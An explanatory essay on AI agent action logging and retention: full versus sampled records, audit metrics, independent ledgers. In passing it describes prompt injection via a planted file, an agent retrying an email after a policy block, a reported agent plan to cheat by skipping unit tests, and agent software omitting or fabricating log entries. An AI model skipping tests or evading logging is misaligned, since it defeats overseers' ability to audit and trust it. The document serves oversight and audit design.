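# How much of an AI agent's action log to keep: complete records or selected, indexed ones

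## What an agent's action log contains and what keeping it involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which let it carry out a task in steps, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending a message or handing part of the job to another agent. A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. The software around the model can record a run in an action log, which contains the agent's inputs, its reasoning, its actions and their results. A transcript is the full text of a single run, including the model's written reasoning if the software stores it.

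People open the log when something has gone wrong, or when someone claims that it has. A customer complains that an email disclosed her address, or a security team finds a table missing from a database. The investigator depends on what the organisation recorded and has kept. Some organisations record every action and keep all the records for a fixed retention period. Others keep selected records under an index, a searchable layer of fields, labels or summaries that points to the records, and others delete most of the log within weeks. These policies reflect different guesses about whether anyone can tell in advance which records will matter, how soon someone will ask for them, and who will have time to read them.

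### One run, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks an office agent to summarise the ten documents in a folder and email the summary to the project team. The user's firm requires a person to approve outgoing mail.

A run begins when the model receives the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools. Some facts about the set-up belong with this text, since a different model can behave differently when given the same words. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a database design for agent records, stores the model's name and settings with the messages, along with measurements such as delays and token counts (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). If an agent starts subagents, each has its own session, so the record of the run becomes a tree of sessions.

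Next the agent lists the folder and opens the files. Each opening is a tool call, with a name, arguments (which file) and a result (the file's text), which then enters the model's next prompt. The result matters to an investigator because a document can carry a prompt injection, text written to divert the agent from its task. If file seven tells the agent to copy the summary to an outside address, an investigator can find that instruction in a log that includes the file's text as the agent read it. The file's name alone may not be enough, since somebody could have edited the file in the meantime.

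Many models write out their reasoning between calls, but logging it is less common than logging inputs and results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, including sixteen logging designs that it compares field by field. Most of the designs record inputs and results, while fewer record reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted. Wang, Sun and colleagues explain that software can observe inputs and outputs directly, but someone has to arrange for reasoning and permissions to be logged.

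Some designers deliberately leave the agent's reasoning out of the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder with eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent drew on, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task. They omit reasoning because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want it kept. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. They also concede that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so it is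 better used to guide an investigation than as proof of why the agent acted.

A person approves the email before the agent sends it. A useful log entry names the approver and gives the time and the exact draft that the person saw. A useful log also records the steps before the approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the final send, an investigator cannot tell a run with no blocked attempts from a retry that got round the policy.

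Finally, the run leaves traces in systems that the agent's software does not control. The mail server has its own entry, the document store may list who opened which file, and the recipients have the email. The owners of those systems set their own retention periods. A firm can also capture actions at the boundary, by intercepting traffic at a gateway or watching the operating system from outside the agent's program. According to Wang and colleagues, boundary capture records activity that logging inside the agent misses, but with less context. A mail server's entry gives a sender, a recipient and a time, and somebody still has to match it to a run and to the instruction that started the run. Only a few of the designs in the survey combine boundary capture with logging inside the agent.

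In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell and colleagues define an agent's activity log as "a record of all of its inputs and outputs". It covers both the model and the scaffolding, the surrounding code that assembles prompts, filters text and runs tools. Each component has a separate log so that an investigator can see which one failed, and timestamps and anonymised identifiers link the logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete records by default, but say that a retention policy has to balance the possible need for complete logs against storage cost and privacy. As an example, they cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage rules. They suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period like this and extend it if an investigation requires more time.

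### Capturing, keeping, indexing and reviewing

Logging an agent's actions involves four decisions. Capture determines which events, and which fields of each event, the software records. Keeping determines which of those records are retained and for how long. Indexing determines how people can find a record later, and reviewing determines which records a person or an automated system examines. A firm that says "we log everything" has described only capture. A firm can reduce its log by sampling either at capture or afterwards, and a legal duty to log, where one applies, may settle some of these decisions.

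Suppose two firms run the folder agent. The first captures every layer and keeps it all in cheap storage, indexed only by date and run number. Eight months later it still has the email, the ten documents and the approval, but an employee who wants to find every run that sent mail outside the company has to search the raw text of every run. The second firm indexes every action by tool, recipient, approver and outcome, and deletes the full text after 30 days. On day 60 it can list every outside recipient within seconds and name the person who approved each message, but it can't show what any of the messages contained.

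A small experiment by Bindschaedler and colleagues gives some idea of the first firm's difficulty. They planted failures in simulated agent logs and compared a text search over plain log files with a lookup on named fields. The text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. The text search for the delegation behind the harmful action returned 13, again with one correct. The field lookups returned only the correct event. The paper acknowledges that the set-up favours the index, because the team wrote the queries themselves and compared the index with plain files rather than a mature audit product. The plain log did contain the policy check, but an investigator would have had to discard 78 other matches to find it.

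The same recorder makes the second firm's policy workable by storing each event in two parts. A compact record contains an identifier, a time, the tool's name and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content). The content itself, which the paper calls the payload, is stored separately and can be encrypted. If the payload disappears, the compact record still shows that an event with that fingerprint took place, but nobody can recover the content from it.

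Some mistakes in the four decisions are easier to repair than others. A firm that indexed badly can build a better index later, provided the text still exists, and it can start reviewing old runs whenever it has the staff. Deletion is permanent unless a copy survives elsewhere. Failure to capture is usually permanent too. Nian and colleagues note that later analysis cannot supply a field that was never captured and left no trace in what survives.

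### Action coverage and record fidelity

Two measures from *Auditable Agents* describe how good the captured record is. Both start from the actions that a policy might concern, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Action coverage is the share of those actions that appear in the log at all:

action coverage = relevant actions with an entry in the log ÷ relevant actions that occurred

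Record fidelity is calculated only for actions that appear in the log. It is the fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct each action that the log preserves, averaged across those actions. In the paper's example, an agent calls a database, and the log records the call but omits the query and the data returned. Coverage for that action is complete, but fidelity is close to zero. An investigator can see that the agent consulted the customer database but cannot find out whose record it read.

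Coverage and fidelity should be read together, and even then they can mislead. The folder run has thirteen relevant actions: one listing, ten file reads, one approval and one email. Suppose the log misses the approval, so that coverage is 12/13, or 0.92. Suppose also that the entries for the listing and the reads are complete, but the email's entry has only two of its five necessary fields, recording the tool's name and the time but not the recipient, the body or the result. Fidelity is then (11 + 0.4)/12, or 0.95. Both scores are high, but the log doesn't show whether the email was approved, who it went to or what it said, which is what anyone asking about this run would likely want to know. The scores miss this because both measures give a routine file read the same weight as an email sent outside the organization. Nian and colleagues leave each deployment to set its own passing scores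 and say that they have no empirical guidance on what those should be.

Coverage also cannot be measured from the log alone, because an action that bypassed the recorder leaves no visible gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do. To find out what share of the agent's actions was recorded, a firm would have to compare the log with an independent source, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

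Missing fields also limit what a larger archive can show. If a rule requires a user's approval before a certain tool is used, but no log entry has an approval field, the rule is undecidable from the log, so an auditor can establish neither compliance nor a breach, however many runs the archive holds. The paper proves this and calls it "not a deep result, but … a consequential one". A firm with a poor set of fields therefore gains little on such questions by keeping its records longer.

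*Auditable Agents* gives only indirect evidence of how well existing systems meet its definitions. Nian and colleagues ran a static analysis tool, which inspects source code without running it, on six prominent open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The tool reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them (44%) critical and placed 134 in its highest tier of confidence, and 64% of the total concerned tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper doesn't score any of the six projects on coverage or fidelity. Instead, it treats the security findings as a proxy for poor auditability, arguing that a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy action records.

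I think that inference, as stated, needs more support when applied to a log, because a program can have an injection flaw and still record its actions accurately.

 

The raw count may also include many false positives. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automatic triage set aside 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected plugin privileges that the project had intended. The team used its own tools and examined no commercial system. Wang and colleagues' comparison of sixteen logging designs is more direct evidence on the narrower question of missing fields, although it covers published designs, not the logs that firms keep in practice.

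### How much space the records take

Writing the records takes little time. *Auditable Agents* reports tests in which a checkpoint that inspects each tool call and signs a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with one to thirty seconds for a typical model response. People argue instead about the cost of storage, and estimates of it differ enormously depending on what they include.

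Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate the storage required by assuming 512 bytes an event, the figure that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on simulated workloads. At that size, a run with a thousand events produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. Records in their own prototype averaged 524 bytes. The estimate covers only compact audit records, which consist mostly of identifiers, hashes and labels. The full text is stored separately and takes up additional space.

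*The Hidden Footprint* (2026) has the full-text measurement closest to the folder run. It gave several agent frameworks the same scripted task of three reads and one answer. The reads contained 182.7 KB of material. Afterwards LangGraph had 592 KB on disk, CrewAI 624 KB and InfiAgent 1,254 KB, while LlamaIndex stored barely more than the material itself. Four compact records of 512 bytes each would take up about 2 KB, so the three larger stores are roughly 300 to 600 times that size. A million runs a day would produce about 2 GB of compact records, compared with 0.6 to 1.25 TB in the three larger stores.

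Much of the excess is repetition. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains that an agent that retains its whole history sends that history to the model again with every request, so the prompt keeps growing. In a run of 100 model calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the distinct text comes to 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 MB at four characters a token. That length is realistic, since *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the raw record of a long task at more than 100,000 tokens. But a log that saves every request in full stores 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens, or about 20 MB. Storing each passage once and pointing back to it when it recurs keeps the same information in about a fiftieth of the space.

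How much space full text takes also depends on the kind of work. Coding agents mostly get short outputs from their tools. *TurnCost* (2026) found median outputs of 118 to 286 tokens, in runs with a median length of 60 to 134 turns. If every output were of median length, a run's tool outputs would total around 65 KB, though the real total is higher because a few outputs are very long. Compact records for the same number of turns would take 30 to 70 KB. For such an agent, a firm would save rather little space by discarding full text that is stored without repetition.

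An agent that works through a graphical interface, by contrast, sees screens that can't be fetched again later. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving full screenshots over a thousand events takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent played Minecraft for 12,000 steps, and the run produced 720 MB of full-resolution frames and 46 MB of stored episodes. The store was the agent's working memory and not an audit log, but its searchable index took up only 313 KB, less than one two-thousandth of the space the frames used.

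## The case for recording and keeping everything

People who want to keep the whole log argue that nobody can predict which parts will be needed. When the folder agent emails its summary in March, the firm doesn't know what a client, a regulator or a security team will ask months later. Suppose a supplier discloses in November that some of its documents had carried hidden instructions since the spring. The firm now has to find every run that opened one of them and see what the agent did next. Whoever wrote the retention rule in March had no particular reason to keep the text of routine file reads, and a rule that kept only failed runs and complaints would probably have discarded most of what the firm needs.

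Running the agent again won't recover a lost record. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so a second run on the same request may take a different course. By November the provider may also have replaced the model, and colleagues will have edited the files. Nian and colleagues report a method that partly makes up for a missing log. It plants a faint statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it, and an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly, but when the team removed every agent identifier, attribution to the right agent succeeded only 22 to 24% of the time. The firm must also have the method running beforehand, and the signal cannot show whether an action broke a rule.

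So each deletion gives up answers whose value nobody knew at the time. This doesn't yet show that a firm should keep everything, because an answer of unknown value may be worth nothing. On cost alone, keeping the record of a run pays when

probability that someone needs it × loss if it is missing > cost of keeping it

Suppose that storing the full text of a run for a year costs 0.03 cents, and that being unable to answer a question about the run would cost the firm $300,000. The record is then worth keeping if the chance that anyone needs it exceeds one in a billion. This argument depends largely on storage being cheap. But the same arithmetic would justify keeping almost anything if the assumed loss were large enough, and it leaves out other drawbacks of a large archive, including the risk to the privacy of people whose data the agent handled.

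### A surveillance study on questions about the past

The US National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) deals with a similar choice. In response to a presidential directive, the council's committee examined whether software could let intelligence agencies collect data on chosen targets instead of collecting it in bulk. It defined bulk collection as collection in which a significant portion of the data has no connection with current targets. The committee concluded that no software technique fully replaces bulk collection where analysts rely on it to "answer queries about the past after new targets become known".

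In one of the National Research Council's hypothetical cases, an analyst tracing a network of Somali pirates has identified two targets, A and B. Both have been in phone contact with a third person, C, who may link two parts of the network. If all those calls took place before A or B was identified, an agency that collects only the calls of known targets has no record of them. Collecting A's and B's calls from now on will not reveal the connection, though C may still turn up through contact with another target. An agency with bulk records can look up the old calls.

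The reasoning applies fairly directly to agent logs. A rule that keeps only flagged runs, like collection aimed at known targets, selects by what looked important at the time. The committee acknowledged that new targeted collection can make up for missing history if similar events happen again soon enough, but not if the past events were unique. The argument may therefore fit agent logs even better than telephone calls, because a disputed run happened only once.

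The finding supports recording every event but offers little evidence on whether to keep full transcripts. The committee's cases used only metadata (telephone numbers, email addresses and network addresses), which is more like an index entry for every run than an archive of everything the agent read and wrote. The committee also noted that bulk collection is selective, since no agency can capture all the relevant history, and that the rules usually require agencies to destroy the data after a certain time.

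The committee did not say that bulk collection should continue. Its charge excluded recommendations, and it did not weigh the intelligence that would be lost by ending collection against the privacy that would be gained. Two other official bodies had already judged the bulk collection of telephone metadata unjustified, and the National Research Council saw no conflict between that judgement and its own technical conclusion. A firm could likewise accept that deleting log entries makes some questions permanently unanswerable and still decide to delete them. For agencies that do keep bulk data, the committee proposed controlling its use by isolating the data and having software check each query against the rules and log it permanently.

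### Claims that something did not happen

Showing that an agent never did something is harder than showing that it did. A single email proves that the agent wrote to an outsider, but a firm has to account for every email the agent sent to show that it never did.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out a procedure for checking such claims, which extends the earlier work with Nian and colleagues from single actions to many. Before anyone reads a record, the firm must state four things:

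- the policy, including its version;
- the scope, meaning the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle the claim, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

An auditor can assess a claim that every action an agent took complied with a policy, but not a claim as broad as "Our agent is safe." One proven violation contradicts the compliance claim. The auditor can report it as supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

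In a case Zhao invented for teaching, a firm says that a person approves every external email. An auditor can check a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a grant that a signed-in person had approved beforehand on a separate authorisation server. One email contradicts this claim. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's log is complete for the period and shows no grant. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration, so the auditor can't tell whether it violated the claim.

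In a simpler example, the firm claims that the folder agent sent no email outside the company in March. The agent made 2,000 runs that month and sent one email in each, from an account that no person uses. The agent's software logs these emails, and so does the company's mail gateway, which a different team runs and which all the agent's mail must pass through. If both logs list the same 2,000 emails, all addressed to colleagues, and the auditor has checked that the gateway's log has no gaps, the auditor can report the claim as supported.

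Now suppose the firm kept a random tenth of its runs, and the gateway has already deleted its March log. The auditor finds 200 emails, all to colleagues. If the agent sent one email outside the company, there is a 90% chance that the firm has deleted the record of it. Even if the agent sent 28, a one-tenth sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The auditor can infer that outside emails probably made up no more than about 1.5% of the total, but cannot tell whether there were none, as the firm claimed.

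Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories that leave identical records. In one, every action complied with the policy. In the other, the agent also took an action that violated the policy, but its log omitted that action. An auditor with only those records can't tell which history took place, so no sound rule can return a verdict of "supported".

The proof requires a complete record of the relevant actions, which is less than keeping everything. The second firm described earlier, which indexes every recipient and deletes the full text after 30 days, could support the claim about outside addresses if it had an independent record to check the index against, but not a claim that no email contained a client's home address. Zhao recommends that the independent record hold only the fields the decision rule needs. An operator that can write down its claims in advance can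 therefore keep much less than the full text. The full text is needed for claims that nobody thought to write down, which is the earlier argument about unknown future questions.

### Who chooses what to keep

A firm that selects its records influences what outsiders can later find out about it. A manager who fears an inquiry could classify an awkward kind of run as routine, so that the ordinary rule deletes it. Honest selection can have the same effect. If an automated monitor selects which runs to keep, the firm loses the runs in which the monitor missed something, and it would need those runs to find out how well the monitor works. Keeping every run for a fixed period removes this discretion and makes missing records easier to notice.

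A gap inside a record can be hard to see. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent's software omit one of the model's replies from its record in each of 14 runs. They then asked two language models whether these records and 14 honest ones were faithful. The models called 7 and 8 of the incomplete records unfaithful. But one also rejected 5 of the 13 honest records for which it gave a usable answer, and the other rejected 11 of 14, so neither could tell an omission from an honest record. Because the researchers created the omissions, the test is evidence that readers overlook missing material, but not of how often firms hide it.

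A requirement to keep everything limits a firm's discretion over which existing records to discard, but whoever configures the logging can still choose not to record something. For this reason, some proposals try to determine what gets recorded through the system's design.

### Making completeness part of the design

International guidance on managing the risks of agents, published in July 2026, recommends broad logging. Agent developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. They should also let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to work, should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering and use them for alerts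 and incident response. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer must keep their records coherent. The logs are meant to support reconstruction after an incident, but the guidance's principle on auditability sets no retention period.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a system that produces complete records as part of its normal operation. Tallam separates logging, in which programmers choose which events to record for debugging, from audit, in which the records have a fixed structure and are "complete by construction". A component called the reasoning plane rules on each proposed action before it takes effect, and every ruling produces an evidence record. Four other components, which control the network, identities, devices and data, add whether they carried out the ruling. The finished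 record contains the chain of people and agents that delegated the authority, the decision, the policy clauses behind it and links to the records of related steps.

The links between records let an auditor distinguish a missing record from a step that never happened, because each surviving record identifies its neighbours. Tallam tested this on a thousand synthetic workflows. Reconstructions from partial records always set an outer limit that included everything the workflow had done, and the limit never widened as more records became available. An investigator with only some of the records could therefore rule out some actions, even without knowing exactly what the agent did.

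This is a design with a partial implementation. Tallam argues for its guarantees without formally proving them, and leaves testing the full system on a live agent benchmark to later work. Completeness covers only actions that pass through the reasoning plane. Tallam also leaves storage and retention to the enterprise, so a set of records that is complete when the agent acts may no longer be complete a year later. The paper notes that because the records form a cryptographic chain, a firm that deletes old entries must either keep the proofs that connect the rest or accept a date before which nobody can verify that the set is complete.

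### When the agent's own software writes the log

The main objection to keeping everything is that no firm has a complete log to keep. A typical log misses some layers of a run, and the software that runs the agent often writes it. Dai and colleagues found that, in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, only this software wrote the log. Thirteen kept no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software. The other three kept append-only logs, but the software still wrote them.

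Such records can omit actions unintentionally. The coding agent SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the software rejects the reply, requests a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection message. In 19 of 28 runs with the model GPT-5.5, SWE-agent rejected replies for this or one other reason, and the saved records lacked those tool calls but all looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Keeping every SWE-agent record would not recover the missing calls, because they were never saved.

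Cryptographic protection doesn't solve this problem. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, to another coding agent's records. They then made the agent's software omit a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it can only detect changes made after the software writes the record.

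Defenders of comprehensive recording can reply that a firm should check the log against records the agent's software does not write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger where the software calls the model and where it acts on its environment, two points it cannot avoid. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log was fabricated by the software. According to Zhao, this comparison exposed all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed. In a further test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On a separate set of 115 altered records, a panel of human readers without the ledger noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean originals.

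The improvement came from comparing the two records mechanically. When the researchers gave model readers the ledger along with the record, the share of runs in which the readers identified the fault changed by two points or less on the main set. The tests also used coding tasks in a sandbox the researchers controlled. A deployed agent may have routes that no gateway monitors, and Zhao notes that an audit cannot rule out an action that bypasses every recorded path. A second record can also expose a gap without explaining it. In Zhao's teaching case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. Because people may share the account, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

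To check the log in this way, a firm has to keep the other records for as long as the log itself. If it stores its agent's log for five years but the mail gateway deletes its own after 90 days, then from day 91 an auditor has only the account that the agent's software wrote. A policy of keeping everything therefore has to include the independent records, which may belong to other teams or companies that would rather delete them sooner.

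## The case for keeping a selected and indexed part

Supporters of selective retention argue that an agent's runs are too alike to justify keeping them all, even if nobody knows which one an investigator will ask about. An office agent that summarises folders does nearly the same thing two thousand times a month, and its transcripts differ mostly in the documents it read, which the firm usually holds elsewhere. On this view, a few hundred well-labelled runs that people can find and read are more useful than a complete archive that nobody opens, and they cost less to store and search.

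How much money a firm saves by keeping less of its log depends on scale. In *Mint*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied traces at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. A trace is the record of one request as it passes through a company's software services. The five services with the most trace data stored an average of 7,639 GB a day, which at $0.50 per GiB a month comes to about $115,000 a month. At that price, the roughly 0.6 MB that the LangGraph framework stored for a four-step task would cost a third of a cent a year. A firm with 2,000 such runs a month would pay about $80 a year to keep the last twelve months of runs, while an operator with a million runs a day would pay about $1.2 million. A small firm would save very little, so its reasons for keeping less have to be usefulness or privacy.

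### Choosing before the run begins

Engineers at large websites faced this choice before AI agents existed. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google traced requests through its services. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and engineers needed to see which of them had slowed it down. Dapper recorded only a fraction of the requests, about one in 1,024 in its first production version.

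Dapper used head sampling, in which the software decides whether to keep a request's records before it knows how the request will turn out. In a common version, it gives each request a random identifier, converts the identifier into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the records if the number is below the chosen sampling rate. Every machine that handles the request can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, so the system keeps all of a request's records or none. For an agent, one identifier could cover the main run and all its subagents.

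Google traced only a sample of requests, partly to avoid slowing its services. Tracing every request raised the average delay in a web-search cluster by 16.3%, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The added delay matters much less for agents, which respond far more slowly anyway. But Google also had to limit storage. Even after sampling, its clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks, so Google discarded more of the data before it reached the central store.

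Sigelman and colleagues argue that aggressive sampling does little harm in a busy service because any notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. This is convincing for the questions Google's engineers were asking. If searches are slow because two services interact badly, any of the thousands of slow searches will show it. But if a customer asks whether an agent disclosed her address, only the record of the run that handled her file can answer her. Sigelman and colleagues also concede that services with less traffic may miss important events at low sampling rates. Google was therefore moving to adaptive sampling, which aims for a fixed number of traces per unit of time, so a quiet service keeps traces of a larger share of its requests than a busy one.

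Current guidance recommends sampling only under fairly strict conditions. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose standards many monitoring tools follow. Its page *Sampling* suggests considering it at 1,000 or more traces a second, or when most traffic is healthy and varies little. The page advises against sampling for systems that produce tens of small traces a second or fewer, and where regulation forbids dropping data. A million agent runs a day is only about twelve a second, so by volume alone even a large agent operator might not need to sample, although an agent's trace is seldom small. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends full tracing for agents, to capture their long chains of reasoning. MLflow makes a tool for that purpose, so it has an interest in recommending it.

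### What a random one per cent preserves

If a firm keeps each run's transcript with an independent probability of 1%, the chance that it has at least one transcript of an incident involving *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Runs involved in the incident | Chance of keeping at least one | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 3 |
| 700 | 99.9% | 7 |

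An incident confined to one run is lost 99% of the time. One that spreads over 700 runs will almost certainly appear in at least one saved transcript, but on average in only about seven. Seven transcripts may be enough for someone to notice that agents have been copying files to an outside address, but they are unlikely to show which run did it first or how the others learned of the address. If two of the agents exchanged messages, the firm has only one chance in 10,000 of holding both transcripts.

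The 99.9% figure also depends on the firm deciding separately whether to keep each run. If all 700 runs were subagents of one parent and shared its identifier, head sampling would keep the whole group 1% of the time and lose all of it 99% of the time. A firm whose agents start many subagents needs to know whether it samples each run separately or the whole group together.

A random 20% sample of an agent's runs contains only about a fifth of the failed runs, but the proportion of failures in it is close to the proportion among all runs. The sample therefore helps a developer tell whether the agent is getting worse, but it doesn't help a customer whose run is among the missing four-fifths. Sellers of monitoring tools sometimes blur this difference between measuring failures and having records of them. Arize, for example, tells developers of AI applications that sampling 20% of traces doesn't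 mean they see only 20% of failures, because the sample is representative.

### Choosing once the outcome is known

In tail sampling, the software holds all of a run's records until the run has finished, then applies its rules and keeps or discards the whole set. A firm might keep every run that returned an error or took unusually long, and a larger share of runs by a newly installed version of the agent. OpenTelemetry says that large systems that need to sample almost always need tail sampling, because head sampling alone cannot guarantee that they keep the traces with errors.

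Tail sampling is harder to operate. The system has to store everything while it waits, which can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, and engineers have to revise the rules as the software changes. If the sampler falls behind, it may have to fall back on a cruder rule. (Related designs hold full detail in a buffer until some trigger fires.)

An agent's run may also end before its outcome is known. If the folder agent sends its summary to the wrong client, the mail server accepts the message, the tool reports success, and nothing looks wrong until the client complains. A rule that keeps only the logs of runs with errors would have discarded that run's log weeks earlier.

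In risk-weighted sampling, the firm selects runs based on what the agent did as well as whether it reported an error. The more harm a run could have done, the higher its chance of being kept. The firm might keep every run that sent email outside the company, half of those that used a new tool, and 1% of the rest. It can decide whether to keep a run beforehand, based on the agent's permissions, or afterwards, based on the agent's actions.

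A risk score also has to combine many steps into one number, and averaging can hide the important step. If 59 steps of a 60-step run score 0.1 for risk and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.11, lower than that of a run in which every step scores 0.2. *TRACER* (2026) tested several ways of combining signals from individual steps into a score for predicting agent failures. It found that taking the maximum worked better than adding or multiplying them, because failures tended to appear as a few sharp spikes of uncertainty. The score measures uncertainty rather than harm, so an agent that confidently emails the wrong person could still score low.

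### Weighting the runs that remain

A firm that keeps risky runs more often than routine ones ends up with an archive that makes its agent look more dangerous than it is. It can correct for this if it knows each run's chance of being kept. Each kept run in which the event occurred counts as one divided by that chance:

estimated number of events = sum of (1 ÷ chance of keeping the run), over the kept runs with the event

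This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the sampling. A run with probability *p* of being kept adds 1/*p* to the total if the firm keeps it and nothing if it doesn't. On average it therefore adds *p* × 1/*p* = 1, its true count, whatever *p* is.

Suppose 1,000 of a firm's 100,000 runs sent email outside the company. The firm keeps all 1,000 and a random 1% of the other 99,000, or about 1,990 transcripts in total. Reviewers find a wrong attachment in 30 of the external runs and five of the others. Each of those five represents 100 runs, so the estimated total is 30 + 5 × 100 = 530, or about 0.5% of all runs. Dividing 35 by 1,990 would instead give 1.8%, more than three times as much.

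An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one case. With 700 affected runs and a 1% sample, the estimate falls between 500 and 900 only about two-thirds of the time. If an incident affected one run, the estimate has a 99% chance of being 0 and a 1% chance of being 100. These estimates average out to one, but neither would help someone investigate the incident.

The method also requires that every run have some chance of being kept, so it can't correct an archive that holds only flagged runs. Adding even a small random sample of unflagged runs fixes this, provided the firm records the sampling rate. Dapper stored the sampling probability with each trace. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* now specifies a threshold that is passed along with the trace. Software can use it to calculate an "adjusted count", the number of original spans that each kept span represents. Elastic's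 *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* gives an example in which a rate of about 1% produces an adjusted count of about 100.

### Triage of agent runs

Several teams have tried to identify the agent runs most worth reading. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) proposes a method that needs no extra model calls. The software searches for phrases and patterns that suggest trouble, such as a user rephrasing a request or asking for a human, a tool returning nothing, or an agent repeating the same call. It also searches for signs of success, such as a user's thanks, because developers can learn from good runs too.

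One study tested a method of selecting runs by signals, using existing runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers deal with airline and retail agents. It compared 100 runs drawn at random, 100 with at least ten user messages, and 100 selected by signals. Three annotators, who didn't know how each run had been chosen, judged whether it gave a developer enough evidence to form a plausible idea for improving the agent. A majority called 54% of the random runs informative, 74% of the long ones and 82% of those selected by signals.

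The improvement over random choice is large, but the eight-point lead over picking long conversations could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The case for the signals is stronger among runs in which the agent completed its task, where 67% of the chosen runs were informative, compared with 41% of the random ones. These runs were often informative because the agent had broken a policy or used its tools inefficiently on the way to the right result. Annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as informative.

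These results support using signals to decide what to read first, but they give much less support for deleting the rest. The study measured how many of the selected runs were useful, not how many useful runs the method missed. If 54% of a pool of 10,000 runs are informative, a reader who takes the top hundred gets about 82 informative runs and leaves more than 5,300 behind. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method won't find a run that reads fluently and behaves normally but is factually wrong. A developer looking for ideas can tolerate missing such runs, but an auditor may be looking for them.

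*EviSearch* (2026) used AI agents to extract clinical-trial results into tables and flagged cells for review, mainly where the agents disagreed. The flagged cells were 15.6% of all cells but contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.0%. The filter therefore more than doubled the accuracy gained from review, but 60% of the errors were in cells it didn't flag. Table cells are simpler than agent runs, so these figures may not apply to agent logs.

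More elaborate filters add stages. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) calculates 31 simple features from a web agent's log, including loops, repeated actions and execution errors. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) starts with signals that take little compute and suggests having a model judge only the ambiguous traces. It advises against automatically stopping a run after an early warning, because some runs recover. Its evidence is thin, with ten traces in one evaluation and thirty in another.

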